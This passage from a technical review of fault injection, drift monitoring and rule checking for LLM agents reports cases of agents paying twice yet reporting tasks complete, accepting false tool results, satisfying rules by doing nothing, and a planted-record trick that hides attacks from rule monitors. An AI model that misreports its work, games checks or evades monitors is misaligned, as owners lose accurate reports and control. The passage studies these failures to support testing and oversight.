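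Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, used a similar comparison with better controls. They made messages between agents arrive late, incomplete, out of date or corrupted, or not arrive at all. Their study covers 100 tasks and more than 29,000 runs, with three models and three ways of connecting the agents. Each faulted run has a matching clean run with the same task, model and connections. Messages in the clean run pass through the same interception software, which leaves them unchanged. Netflix starts fresh servers for its control group for much the same reason. Zhou and colleagues then measured how often the fault led to failure where the clean run had succeeded.

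Agents working in a chain or under a supervisor lost between 96.5% and 97.2% of these successes. With a second path that carries the working agent's findings directly to the agent that makes the final decision, the loss was between 36.8% and 61.6%. Ordinary variation is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The timing of the fault also suggests that the second path caused the difference. When a message disappeared at the final handover, the second path raised success by about 66 percentage points compared with the chain, but when it disappeared before the two paths split, the difference was less than one point.

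The size of the benefit depends partly on where the researchers injected the fault, which affected one path but not the other. In a follow-up, the same fault affected every path, and none of the 18 runs succeeded.

### Drops in percentage points

Zhou and colleagues refer to AgentChaos, which tampers with the traffic between an agent and its model. It can make the model return an error, an empty reply, a reply cut off early or garbled text, either once, in a burst, at random or on every call. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the tool's project page, reports results for five agent systems and 65 fault settings. The baseline is the success rate without faults, and the result is how far it falls. These are the average falls, in percentage points, for four of the systems on a set of programming problems:

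| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, in which each agent passes its work to the next, is the least robust of the four systems with every model. EvoMAC is the most robust with Claude but the second most fragile with each of the other three models. These results only partly support the developers' claim that the ranking is identical for all four models, and that robustness therefore depends on how a system is built and not on its model.

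A fall in percentage points also depends on the starting level. The fifth system lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks. It could handle faults very well, or it could have solved few of the tasks even without faults, since a system that succeeds 2% of the time can't lose more than two points. The project page gives the falls but not the fault-free rates. Jia and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting a share of the original successes, but that measure has the problem of relying on a single clean run.

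### Delays and interrupted actions

A fault-free run can provide a baseline for measures other than task success. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* records every model call, tool call and message in a fault-free run, then repeats the task with a fault and aligns the two records. Its developers delayed one step by a second and divided the extra running time by the length of the delay. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times in every condition.

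In a simple system of two agents, delaying a model call added 1.05 seconds on average and delaying a message added 1.3. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test software together, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds. The developers conclude that small delays can cascade through a complicated system. Another explanation is that ChatDev's running time varies even without injected delays. If two clean runs of the same task can differ by a minute, comparing them would show a 60-second difference with no delay injected. ChatDev's medians, 14 and 7 seconds, are far below its averages, so a small number of very slow runs must account for much of the effect. Comparing clean runs with each other would show how much ChatDev's running time varies without injected delays.

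Xu's study of interrupted tool actions has the cleanest baseline. Without a fault, each of the four versions of the software completed all 1,000 of its operations, so even a few failures under an injected fault are significant. But because Xu replayed stored model responses, the baseline measures the software rather than an agent.

The success rate also doesn't show how much protection slows the system. All four versions had a perfect success rate without faults, but the full version, which prevented duplicates and worked out what had happened after a crash, ran at about one seventh of the speed of the simplest. When Xu injected faults that interfered with saving a record of the action, the full version left 75 of 100 operations unresolved instead of marking them complete without a record. Whether those 75 count as failures depends on whether the owner cares more about finishing every operation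 or about never claiming an action without proof.

### Faults that an agent doesn't notice

In several of these studies, agents handled an obvious error better than a wrong or incomplete answer that looked normal. *AgentCheck* tested five combinations of model and agent design, with ten trials for each type of fault. When a tool failed to run properly, agents passed an average of 9.2 trials out of ten. When it returned bad data, they passed fewer than five. *AgentChaos* found that replies cut off early did the most harm, while timeouts and server errors did less because agents noticed them and tried again.

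Failures caused by messages between agents can also go unnoticed at first. Among failures with complete records, Zhou and colleagues found that 76% of those caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with none of those caused by missed deadlines. Faults are also hard to diagnose afterwards. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, the best model identified which of ten fault types had occurred in only 24.8% of cases. Providing a matching fault-free record helped with some types.

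Measuring task success has the advantage that it can reveal a fault that neither the agent nor its monitoring software detected, because the verifier checks the result independently. Netflix measures video starts for a similar reason.

The comparison is only fair, though, if the agent could have done better. Some faults in *MAS-FIRE* change the user's request, for example from "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately". An agent that then sorts the data by name has acted reasonably, but it fails if the checker still expects the data to be sorted by revenue. Jia and colleagues found that such faults reduced the coding system's score to 13.7% or less, but this may partly be because the system followed the altered request.

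He and colleagues have a stricter rule for choosing faults. They accept a false tool result only if at least one permitted sequence of actions would let the agent see contradicting evidence before it uses the result. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result and concern the same item and the same request. An agent may still miss the evidence, but the test doesn't require it to know something it couldn't have found out.

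### Observed baselines and declared targets

All of these comparisons use an observed baseline, the agent's performance without a fault. An owner can instead declare a target, such as completing 99% of bookings even when the payment service is slow. A target doesn't depend on the agent's past behavior, so the owner can test against it even if the agent has performed poorly or has never been used.

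An agent can do well against its own baseline and badly against a fixed target, or the reverse. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks without an injected fault and 59% with one. Its success rate barely changes, so a steady-state hypothesis based on its own baseline would hold, but it falls far short of a 99% target with or without the fault. Suppose another agent drops from 99.9% to 99.3%. The fault makes failures seven times as common, but the agent still meets the target.

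An agent's owner therefore needs both a target for task success, to judge whether the agent is good enough, and fault-free runs for comparison. If the agent misses the target when a fault is injected, only that comparison can show whether the fault is the cause.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends written acceptance criteria for each fault scenario, covering which fallback should take over, how much worse the agent may perform and how quickly it should recover. It also advises running the experiments at least once a month. Targets can also come from a program's documentation. Bernstein, a program that coordinates several agents, has a fault-injection tool. According to its *Chaos engineering* guide, the tool is meant to prove that Bernstein survives the failures its documentation claims it survives, such as an agent dying in the middle of a task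 or a disk filling up.

High success rates take many runs to confirm. To be 95% confident that an agent completes at least 99% of tasks under a given fault, its owner needs 299 independent runs without a failure. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs in total, with no further failures. If an agent ran each of the 20 tasks in *ReliabilityBench* twice and succeeded every time, its true success rate could still be about 93%.

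A completion rate also means little for an agent that has only one long job. Recovery time is more useful because an owner can judge it after a single fault. For example, the debugging assistant could have a target of resuming work within ten minutes of a failed search tool coming back. The owner could then tell whether the assistant got stuck, but not whether it resumed work on the right bug.

### How far the approach reaches

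Bounded tasks, simulated tools and automatic checkers provide a baseline that open-ended work lacks, but each leaves out something that matters for a long-running agent.

The tasks are short, and success on them may underestimate or overestimate success on longer jobs. Steps in a long job affect one another, and agents can sometimes repair earlier damage, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps is an unreliable way to estimate the result. For 100 steps with a 99% chance of success each, it would give 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which an agent on a website's administration pages lost one observation while it was still working. In 82 of them, the agent later received another copy of the table it needed, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a second copy failed. A longer job may offer more opportunities to recover like this, but it also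 gives a mistake more time to spread.

Simulated tools can make recovery easier than it would be with real ones. In *ReliabilityBench*, a tool call that times out returns an error without running the tool, so retrying is always safe. That may be one reason agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts. A benchmark that included only these harmless timeouts would reward a habit of retrying, which is dangerous when a confirmation is lost, as in Xu's study.

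An owner could bring some of this control to a long-running agent. Every week, they could copy the debugging assistant and all its notes into a sandbox and give the copy the same 50 bugs with known fixes. A drop in its success rate after a fault would suggest that the fault had damaged the assistant's memory or habits. This would work even if the main job had no clear measure of success. But the test only measures whether the assistant can still fix a typical bug, and much of the value of several weeks' work may lie in deciding which bugs to fix.

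Automatic checkers are the hardest part to replace, and even on short tasks they test only the conditions someone wrote into them. The verifier for Bob's trip checks for a reservation on the cheaper flight, so it would accept a run in which the agent booked both that flight and the more expensive one. An agent can also complete a task by doing something its owner has forbidden, and that run would count as normal in the success rate.

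In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the checker marked the run as a failure even though the final answer was correct, because an incomplete message had removed the evidence that the task required. In another part of their study, every faulted run with the second path succeeded, but in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

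## Behavior profiles and drift as a baseline

A success rate records only how a run ended, while an agent's logs also show which tools it called and in what order, what the calls cost, how long it paused and when it asked a person for help. Several researchers propose using these logs to learn what an agent usually does, and treating a departure from that as a warning. Such a behavior profile doesn't require a way to check for the right answer, so it could also cover a long, open-ended job that has no success rate.

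Agent logs offer plenty of material for learning a baseline. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found logs that record each call's inputs, results, time and cost, along with the agent's stated plans and its permissions. They warn that even a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for a given conclusion, and that any conclusion also needs a stated standard of comparison.

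### From a log to an alarm

Building and using a profile takes five steps:

1. Choose the features. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, sorted every action of one deployed agent into four types: exploring, executing, planning and verifying. Other features might be the cost of a task or the number of questions to the user.
2. Collect a reference period, during which people believe the agent is working well. Deng's data cover 347 runs over eight days. Of the 3,015 actions, 46.6% were exploring, 37.5% executing, 12.6% planning and 3.3% verifying. A table of which action follows which adds the order. After executing, for example, the agent executed again 68% of the time.
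3. Compute a distance between recent behavior and the reference.
4. Set an alarm level above the distance that ordinary variation produces.
5. Review the alarms. A person reads the flagged runs and decides whether anything is wrong.

Deng switched on software on the fifth day that warns the agent when it seems to be stuck in a loop, so even Deng's eight days are not one undisturbed reference period.

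*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile from the order of tool calls and from whether the calls make sense together. One agent in the study reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a hospital department. Its run is abnormal if it recommends a department before looking up the symptoms, or if it follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. The method had an F1 score of 0.93 in healthcare and 0.96 in corporate purchasing, each tested with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. F1 combines the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

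The alarm level can determine whether a monitor flags a small change in behavior. In a simulation, *Recursive Governance* (2026) estimated ordinary variation in two ways. Three healthy agents scored more than 1.2 times the alarm level under one estimate and between 0.70 and 0.83 times under the other. The monitor easily detected seven agents with a large, deliberate change in behavior, which scored at least 3.3 times the alarm level.

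### A worked example with the population stability index

Banks have a similar problem. They build a model to predict which customers will fail to repay, and later need to know whether today's customers still resemble the ones they built it on. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index, or PSI, as the most widely used measure for this:

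PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

Here p is a category's share in the reference period, q is its share now, and the sum runs over all categories. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

Suppose searches made up 50% of a customer-service agent's tool calls in the reference period, record updates 30% and refunds 20%. This week the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Searches contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8), or about 0.022, to the PSI, updates contribute nothing, and refunds contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5), or about 0.041. The total is about 0.063, which is little change by the rule of thumb, even though refunds' share of the agent's calls has risen by half.

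Suppose the agent also deletes customers' accounts, and deletions rise from 1 in 100,000 calls to 1 in 10,000. This increase adds 0.00009 × ln(10), or about 0.0002, to the PSI, roughly a three-hundredth of what the shift toward refunds added. If the agent had never deleted an account in the reference period, p would be zero and the PSI infinite. An engineer can avoid this by replacing the zero with a tiny share, but even at one in a billion, the deletions would add only about 0.001.

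du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss a measure that takes the largest relative change in any category. It gives 0.5 for the refunds and 9 for the deletions, so it would catch them. It is also jumpy when categories are small. An action that normally happens once in 100,000 calls will happen three or more times in about 8% of such batches by pure chance. With 20 actions this rare, about four batches in five would contain at least one such false alarm. An owner who already knows that an action is harmful is better off with a fixed rule against it.

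PSI also depends on the amount of data. With three tools and no real change, the average PSI is roughly 2 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of independent calls in the two periods. If an engineer compares 50 calls with a reference of 20, the average is about 0.14, which is above the 0.1 mark. With 10,000 calls in each period, it is 0.0004. A PSI of 0.063 could therefore be noise for a new agent but a clear change for a busy one.

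### What drift studies have measured

Drift is a gradual change in behavior with no single triggering event. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) studies it in 847 simulated workflows, in which teams of agents handle office automation, financial analysis and compliance checks. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. Rath measures 12 features, including the choice and order of tools, the length of answers and how often a person has to step in. Each feature has its own measure of stability, and the weighted average of these measures is an index, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

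Rath defines detectable drift as an index below 0.85. In the simulation, it appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Workflows with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for those above 0.85.

These figures come from a model of how agents might behave, not from agents at work. The early onset could simply mean that 20 interactions are too few to define normal. The first window of 50 that doesn't overlap with the reference ends at interaction 70, so the index often fell almost as soon as there was something to compare. The link with task success is partly built in, because the index includes how often people had to correct the agents.

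Long records from deployed agents are harder to find and much messier. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with its own memory and a limited budget but no assigned task. At first the agents mostly reacted to messages, and later they started more activities themselves. When mass posting brought little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce. But the researchers kept changing the software during the run, often because the agents asked them to. They also made one agent wake less often, because waking every five minutes was using up most of its daily budget. Comparing later behavior with a profile from the first week would have shown all of this as drift, with no way to separate what the agents had learned from what the engineers had altered.

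Some changes are much easier to spot. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events. In one run, an agent that had to deliver a daily digest worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. A profile that included pause lengths would have raised an alarm within days, and the owner would have needed little expertise to see the problem.

### Frozen and rolling references

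An owner has to decide whether to keep comparing an agent with the same reference period. In *Chaos Engineering Has a Blind Spot. Agentic AI Lives in It*, Patil (2026) argues for freezing the reference before injecting any fault, using 50 to 100 representative inputs. Patil describes a support chatbot whose uptime and response time stayed normal through a chaos experiment. Three days later it was answering 7% of questions about returns incorrectly because its document search had become less precise. A frozen reference would have given the team something to compare those answers with. The article is an opinion piece based on anecdotes from company managers, and Patil holds a patent on a related method.

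A frozen reference goes out of date when the work legitimately changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile of the time its coding agent Claude Code works without stopping rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that users trusted the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks. A profile frozen in October would have raised more and more alarms. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, so a profile based on it would still have been usable.

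With a rolling reference, the owner compares this week with last week. A legitimate change then sets off at most a brief alarm before it becomes part of normal, but slow deterioration becomes part of normal too. If the customer-service agent moves one percentage point of its calls from searches to refunds every week, each weekly comparison gives a PSI of 0.0007 or less, too low to raise an alarm. After 30 weeks the shares have gone from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50, and a comparison with the original period gives 0.55, more than twice the level for a substantial change.

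A long-running agent is rarely stationary, so neither kind of reference is enough by itself. An owner can keep both, using the rolling one to catch sudden changes and the frozen one to measure the agent's total change. The frozen reference then needs an occasional update, ideally after someone has checked that the new behavior is good. *Qualixar OS* (2026) does something similar for AI judges, which are models that grade other agents' work. It compares each judge's scores with a fixed reference and suspends any judge that drifts too far. If at least half the judges drift at once, it resets the references from a separate set of trusted examples. Its alarm level of 0.877 seems far too high, though. The distance it uses runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits, and it can reach 0.877 only if the old and new scores overlap by less than an eighth.

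### Why usual is not the same as acceptable

Even with better references, profiles have a more basic problem, because they describe what an agent does and not what it should do. Deng's agent went straight from executing an action to verifying it only 2.1% of the time, which Deng considers its most serious structural weakness. A profile would record this habit as normal, so if the agent began to check its work regularly, the profile would flag the improvement as drift.

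The habit may not have done much harm in this case. All 20 runs in which the agent verified immediately after executing succeeded, but with an overall success rate of 92.5%, that would happen by chance about 21% of the time. The software also has a separate component that reviews the agent's work. However, in 2,000 public records of a different coding agent, Deng found that runs that solved the problem had more checks after edits than runs that didn't.

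*ReLiveGym* contains a clearer case. Some agents started with a poor strategy for selecting items and kept it, which a profile would record as stable behavior. The method in *TraceAegis* could even accept such a habit as normal permanently if it appeared in the reference period, because new data can add to the accepted tool-call patterns but can't remove any.

Profiles also flag sensible behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If its users moved to harder work, a profile would make the agent look as if it had suddenly become hesitant. Deng's warning software originally treated a long run as a sign of trouble, but Deng switched that rule off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

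This is a particular problem for chaos experiments. A steady-state hypothesis based on a profile would predict that the agent behaves as usual despite the fault, but a good agent often has to behave differently when something breaks. In the airline test by He and colleagues, an agent that believes the booking tool's false report and tells the customer the good news is behaving as it does on a normal day, so the hypothesis would hold. It would fail if the agent noticed the problem, looked up the reservation again and asked a person for help, because those steps depart from its profile.

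A score meant to measure quality can have the same bias. Patil's sample program rates an answer by the share of its words that appear in the documents the agent retrieved, and deducts points for phrases such as "not sure". It would therefore reward an answer copied from the wrong document and penalize an honest admission of doubt. Patil offers this score as a placeholder and recommends replacing it with a proper evaluation.

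### Alarms as a guide for human attention

Defenders of profiles can reply that an alarm can simply prompt an investigation. Liu and colleagues flag a run as potentially abnormal and in need of further investigation. Similarly, du Pisanie and colleagues say that a bank still has to find out why its index moved. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a profile sometimes flags good behavior, as long as a person checks each alarm before acting on it.

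This is a good reply. Unlike a chosen measure, a profile can draw attention to a change that nobody thought to measure or forbid. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) illustrates this with a 300-step simulation in which an agent's tool use moves far from its original pattern even though the agent takes no forbidden action.

But reviewers have to be able to keep up with the alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector catches nine of the ten. If it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, reviewers get about 109 alarms a day, and only 8% of them are real. Reported false-alarm rates vary widely. *Skynet* (2026), which models normal behavior from harmless runs alone, reports a rate below 1% on three public benchmarks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless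 runs. At that rate, the company would get more than 6,600 false alarms a day.

The owner of a single long-running agent has fewer alarms and has time to look into each one. If the debugging assistant suddenly stops running tests, its owner can read that day's log to find out whether the tests were broken or the assistant had become careless. The profile can't reveal bad habits that were there from the start, so the owner should also read some randomly chosen stretches of work that raised no alarm. Even if fifty such stretches show no problem, almost 6% of the agent's work could still have one.

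## Fixed rules that need no record of normal behavior

A fixed rule against a harmful action is an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times, regardless of how the system usually behaves. The owner uses it to check whether an action is allowed, rather than whether it is unusual compared with a profile of normal behavior.

Suppose an agent that buys office supplies has spent $300 of its $1,000 monthly budget. It tries to pay a $400 invoice, and the payment tool times out. The agent must not pay twice, exceed its budget or report an unconfirmed payment as complete. If it tries again and both payments go through, it will have paid twice and spent $1,100.

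The owner can recognize this failure on the agent's first day, without comparing the agent with its earlier weeks or a second copy. The rule also forbids double payments even if the agent has made them regularly from the start. Invariants are therefore attractive for a long-running agent, although the owner still needs fault-free runs to find out whether the fault caused a violation.

### How to write a rule

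*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For the purchasing agent, the event is an attempt to call the payment tool. The condition is that the invoice already has a payment, or a payment attempt whose outcome is unknown. The response could be to stop the agent or ask a person.

Rules about the order of events often use temporal logic. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example G(search → F cite), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". This requires the agent to cite something at some point after every search. The rule about unconfirmed payments instead requires that a confirmation for an invoice already exist whenever the agent reports that invoice as paid.

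A program can check a prohibition before each tool call, but a rule that something must eventually happen can't be checked this way because the agent might still do it. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules after the run ends. A long-running agent may have no planned end, so its owner should add a deadline to these rules. If the rule is "Pay every approved invoice within five days", a program can detect a violation on the sixth day.

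An imprecisely worded rule can allow overspending or block a valid payment. After the timeout, the agent has $300 in confirmed payments. A budget rule that counts only those would allow another $700 of spending, and if the delayed $400 payment then went through, the total would be $1,400. The rule therefore has to count unresolved payments as spent. A rule of one payment per invoice would block the second installment of an invoice that allows two.

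Owners also have to decide what happens after a violation. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 required tool calls. Five of the seven followed the procedures better when the software blocked a forbidden call and explained why, but let the call through if the agent insisted. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule gave the worst results for four models, because they had no chance to recover.

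### Which records to check

| Rule | What the program checks | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay twice | Each invoice has at most one payment | The payment provider's ledger |
| Stay within budget | Confirmed and unresolved payments total $1,000 or less | The ledger, the agent's payment requests and the current budget |
| Don't report unconfirmed payments as complete | Every "complete" has an earlier confirmation for the same invoice | The agent's reports and the provider's confirmations |

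The agent's own log is not enough, because it may show one failed payment and one successful one when the ledger shows two successful payments. Xu therefore kept a separate record at the target.

Missing information also makes a rule much less precise. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to make an agent do something harmful. One rule, for example, allows an agent to delete something only after someone has approved it. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of runs without an attack. The records contained no approvals, so every deletion looked unapproved. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, the rules fired in 79.2% of runs without an attack.

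More specific rules, which checked the source of a payee's details, were better at separating attacks from ordinary work. But an attacker could plant one line in the record and hide 94% to 99% of the runs that a simple version of these rules would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues closed this gap by tying the details to the lookup that produced them.

### Combining rules with injected faults

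To test the purchasing agent, an experimenter restores the agent, the ledger and the budget to a known state and makes the payment tool time out. The hypothesis is that all three rules will hold. The experimenter should vary what has happened to the payment when the tool times out: the request may never have arrived, the payment may have gone through without a confirmation, or it may still be in progress. After the agent finishes, the experimenter waits for any delayed payment and then checks the ledger and the agent's report.

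Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran a large set of tests of this kind on agents using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents were told to do everything exactly once. A program, rather than a model, judged the results by comparing the resulting ledger with what each task required. When only the confirmation was lost, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was delayed and took effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it, they repeated the action in 56% of runs.

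Li proves that checking the ledger first cannot always prevent a double payment. Suppose the agent checks after a timeout and finds no payment. It can't tell whether the request was lost or is just late. If the request was lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. An agent that always resends within ten minutes will pay twice whenever the original payment takes longer than that to appear in the ledger.

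One remedy is a known limit on the delay, so the agent can wait it out. Another is an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. The leading models duplicated only 1.5% of the actions that accepted such a key. Li's billing service accepts keys, so the risk for payments made through it is lower than the 56% figure for all the services together, but a payment tool without keys would be more dangerous.

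The success rate mostly did not reflect these violations. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 100% of its tasks despite the faults, but only 77% without duplicating anything. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them.

### Rules that depend on meaning

A program can check a status field marked "complete". If the agent instead writes to the supplier that "the money should be with you by now", someone has to decide whether that counts as reporting the payment as complete.

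Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this difficulty at a simulated refund desk. Mohammadi injected six types of mistake into correct runs, 50 of each. Eight fixed rules caught every mistake of four types, including refunds of the wrong amount. They missed every call to the wrong tool and every invented promise in the reply, such as that the agent had also canceled a subscription. A later rule requiring a fixed order of tools caught all 50 wrong calls, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules.

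Language models can judge meaning, but their error rates vary widely. Mohammadi tested two small models as judges. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares a larger model's safety judgments with a person's, for agents that carry memory from earlier tasks:

| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 43 of 300 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, seeing only the request and reply | 116 of 300 | 33 of 100 |
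| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 3 of 300 | 100 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging agents with memory | 2 of 177 | 112 of 678 |

The Llama judge had very few misses because it flagged almost everything. The best Qwen judge caught only nine of the 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine used the same sentence about a voucher.

All of these judges are old models. In *DailySafe* (2026), the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with manual safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%). These were everyday conversations with images and text, not records of tool use, and the agreement rate doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

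An owner can't simply look up a judge's error rate, either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the rate depends on the runs the judge reads, and that a rate measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another. The same problem could arise within a chaos experiment, because a fault may make runs longer and more confusing. If the judge then raises more false alarms, the fault will appear to cause violations. Experimenters should have people check random samples of runs with and without the fault.

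Even when a judge detects a problem, it may have no suitable category for reporting it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects, but the automatic quality gate flagged none of the conversations. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, and those scores had no effect on the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with carts or order confirmations, 113 of them under "brand voice". A rule against unconfirmed payments likewise needs its own category, and its score needs to affect the test result.

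### Testing against intended behavior

Some practitioners propose starting with what a system is for instead of how it usually behaves. In *Why Agentic AI Demands Intent-Based Chaos Engineering*, Patil (2026) gives the example hypothesis that a model's accuracy stays above 95% while its connections are slow. The test software would apply less stress to components that many others depend on. For the purchasing agent, the intent could be to pay every approved invoice exactly once and on time, even when the payment tool fails. Unlike a prohibition, this intent covers the work the agent is supposed to do.

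Patil has patented the approach and reports that it made executives more willing to allow chaos tests, but gives no measurements. A sample specification in Patil (2026), *What AI Systems Taught Us About the Limits of Chaos Engineering*, contains an apparent mistake. Under the specification, a search system should find more than 92% of the relevant material. If the share falls below 80% after a fault, the specification starts a repair and immediately records the intent as preserved. Otherwise, it labels the system fragile, even if the search still works perfectly. Engineers should test their rules too, for instance by giving the checker one run known to be good and one known to be bad.

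In a July 2026 guide, the software company Red Hat recommends testing agents against expected actions. For example, the message "Hello" should not trigger a web search. Because agents vary, it suggests running each test eight times and requiring, say, 85% success, which means at least seven successes. That may be reasonable for choosing a search tool, although an agent that succeeds in only 70% of runs would still pass about a quarter of the time. It would be a bad standard for payments, since an agent that paid the same bill twice in one of the eight runs would still pass.

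### Deriving rules from a control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), used by safety engineers in fields such as aviation, is a more systematic way to find rules. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system's control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe.

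For example, a command to pay an invoice is unsafe if the agent gives it twice or before anyone has approved the purchase. Not giving it can also be unsafe, because an unpaid supplier may stop delivering. The analysts then look for causes, and an obvious one is missing feedback from the payment tool. This gives them both a rule and a fault to inject.

*The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a set of slides by the Google engineer Yury Niño, combines the two methods in a framework called Fragere. The example is a bank's conversational agent. One proposed experiment delays calls to the bank's systems by five seconds. In another, a customer says they will buy a $2,000 laptop if they save $500 this month, and the agent must not treat this as an order.

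The slides report no measured results. The delay experiment has a loose success criterion, that all functions "work well" in the agent's logs and the bank's systems. The failure it names is a timeout after which the bank doesn't process the transaction. Testing for double payments would also require the case where the bank processes the transaction despite the timeout.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise proposes using STPA to derive an agent's constraints, then enforcing them by controlling which information may reach which tool. It is a research vision and doesn't involve chaos engineering. The published experiments therefore support checking rules under injected faults, but they don't yet support the claim that intent-based testing or STPA finds better rules.

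### What 300 clean runs can show

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that standard temporal logic treats a system as either satisfying a property or not, whereas an agent's safety is a matter of probability. Suppose the purchasing agent breaks no rule in 300 independent runs with a timeout. If the true chance of a violation is p per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

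p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%, which is why confirming a 99% completion rate took 299 clean runs. A company whose agent meets 1,000 such timeouts a year could still have about ten violations. It would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Li found a 0.5% rate of duplicates when confirmations were lost. At that rate, an experimenter has about a 22% chance of seeing no duplicates in 300 runs, and could then correctly put the rate for that fault below 1%. But the same models duplicated more than half of their actions when the request was still on its way. The runs must also be independent, so 300 payments in a single long job don't count as 300 runs.

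A record without alarms is weaker evidence when the checker misses many violations. The best Qwen judge detected only 18% of invented promises. At that detection rate, 300 runs without an alarm give an upper bound on the violation rate of about 5.5%, compared with 1% for a judge that catches every violation.

### Harms that nobody named

A rule can catch harm from a cause its author never considered. In Li's study, the network sometimes delivered the same request twice. The agents saw no error and did not retry, but 74% of the leading models' runs produced a duplicate payment. The rule would catch these duplicates even if its author had thought only of hasty retries, because it counts payments regardless of their cause.

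But the rules only catch harms the owner has specified. Suppose that after several timeouts, the purchasing agent emails the company's bank login to a supplier so the supplier can collect the money. The agent pays once, stays within budget and reports the payment correctly, so all three rules hold. Of the three senses of discovery, rules therefore allow two: they can reveal an unexpected result and lead to an unexpected cause, but they don't reveal a new kind of harm.

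An agent can also satisfy all three rules by doing nothing. If it stops paying invoices after the first timeout, it will never pay twice, overspend or make a false report. Checks of the final state can have the same problem as prohibitions. Mohammadi cites earlier work in which such checks gave credit to benchmark runs that returned nothing. Stricter rules can give an agent more reason to do nothing, especially if the owner ends a run after a few violations.

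The owner therefore also needs a measure of useful work, such as the share of approved invoices that the agent pays exactly once by the due date. An idle agent scores zero, and an invoice paid twice doesn't count. Like any success rate, this score needs a declared target and fault-free runs for comparison. The purchasing agent's work can be checked against a list of approved invoices. The debugging assistant's owner can forbid it to delete tests, but has no complete list of the work it should do.

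## How open-ended trials recognize a failure without a baseline

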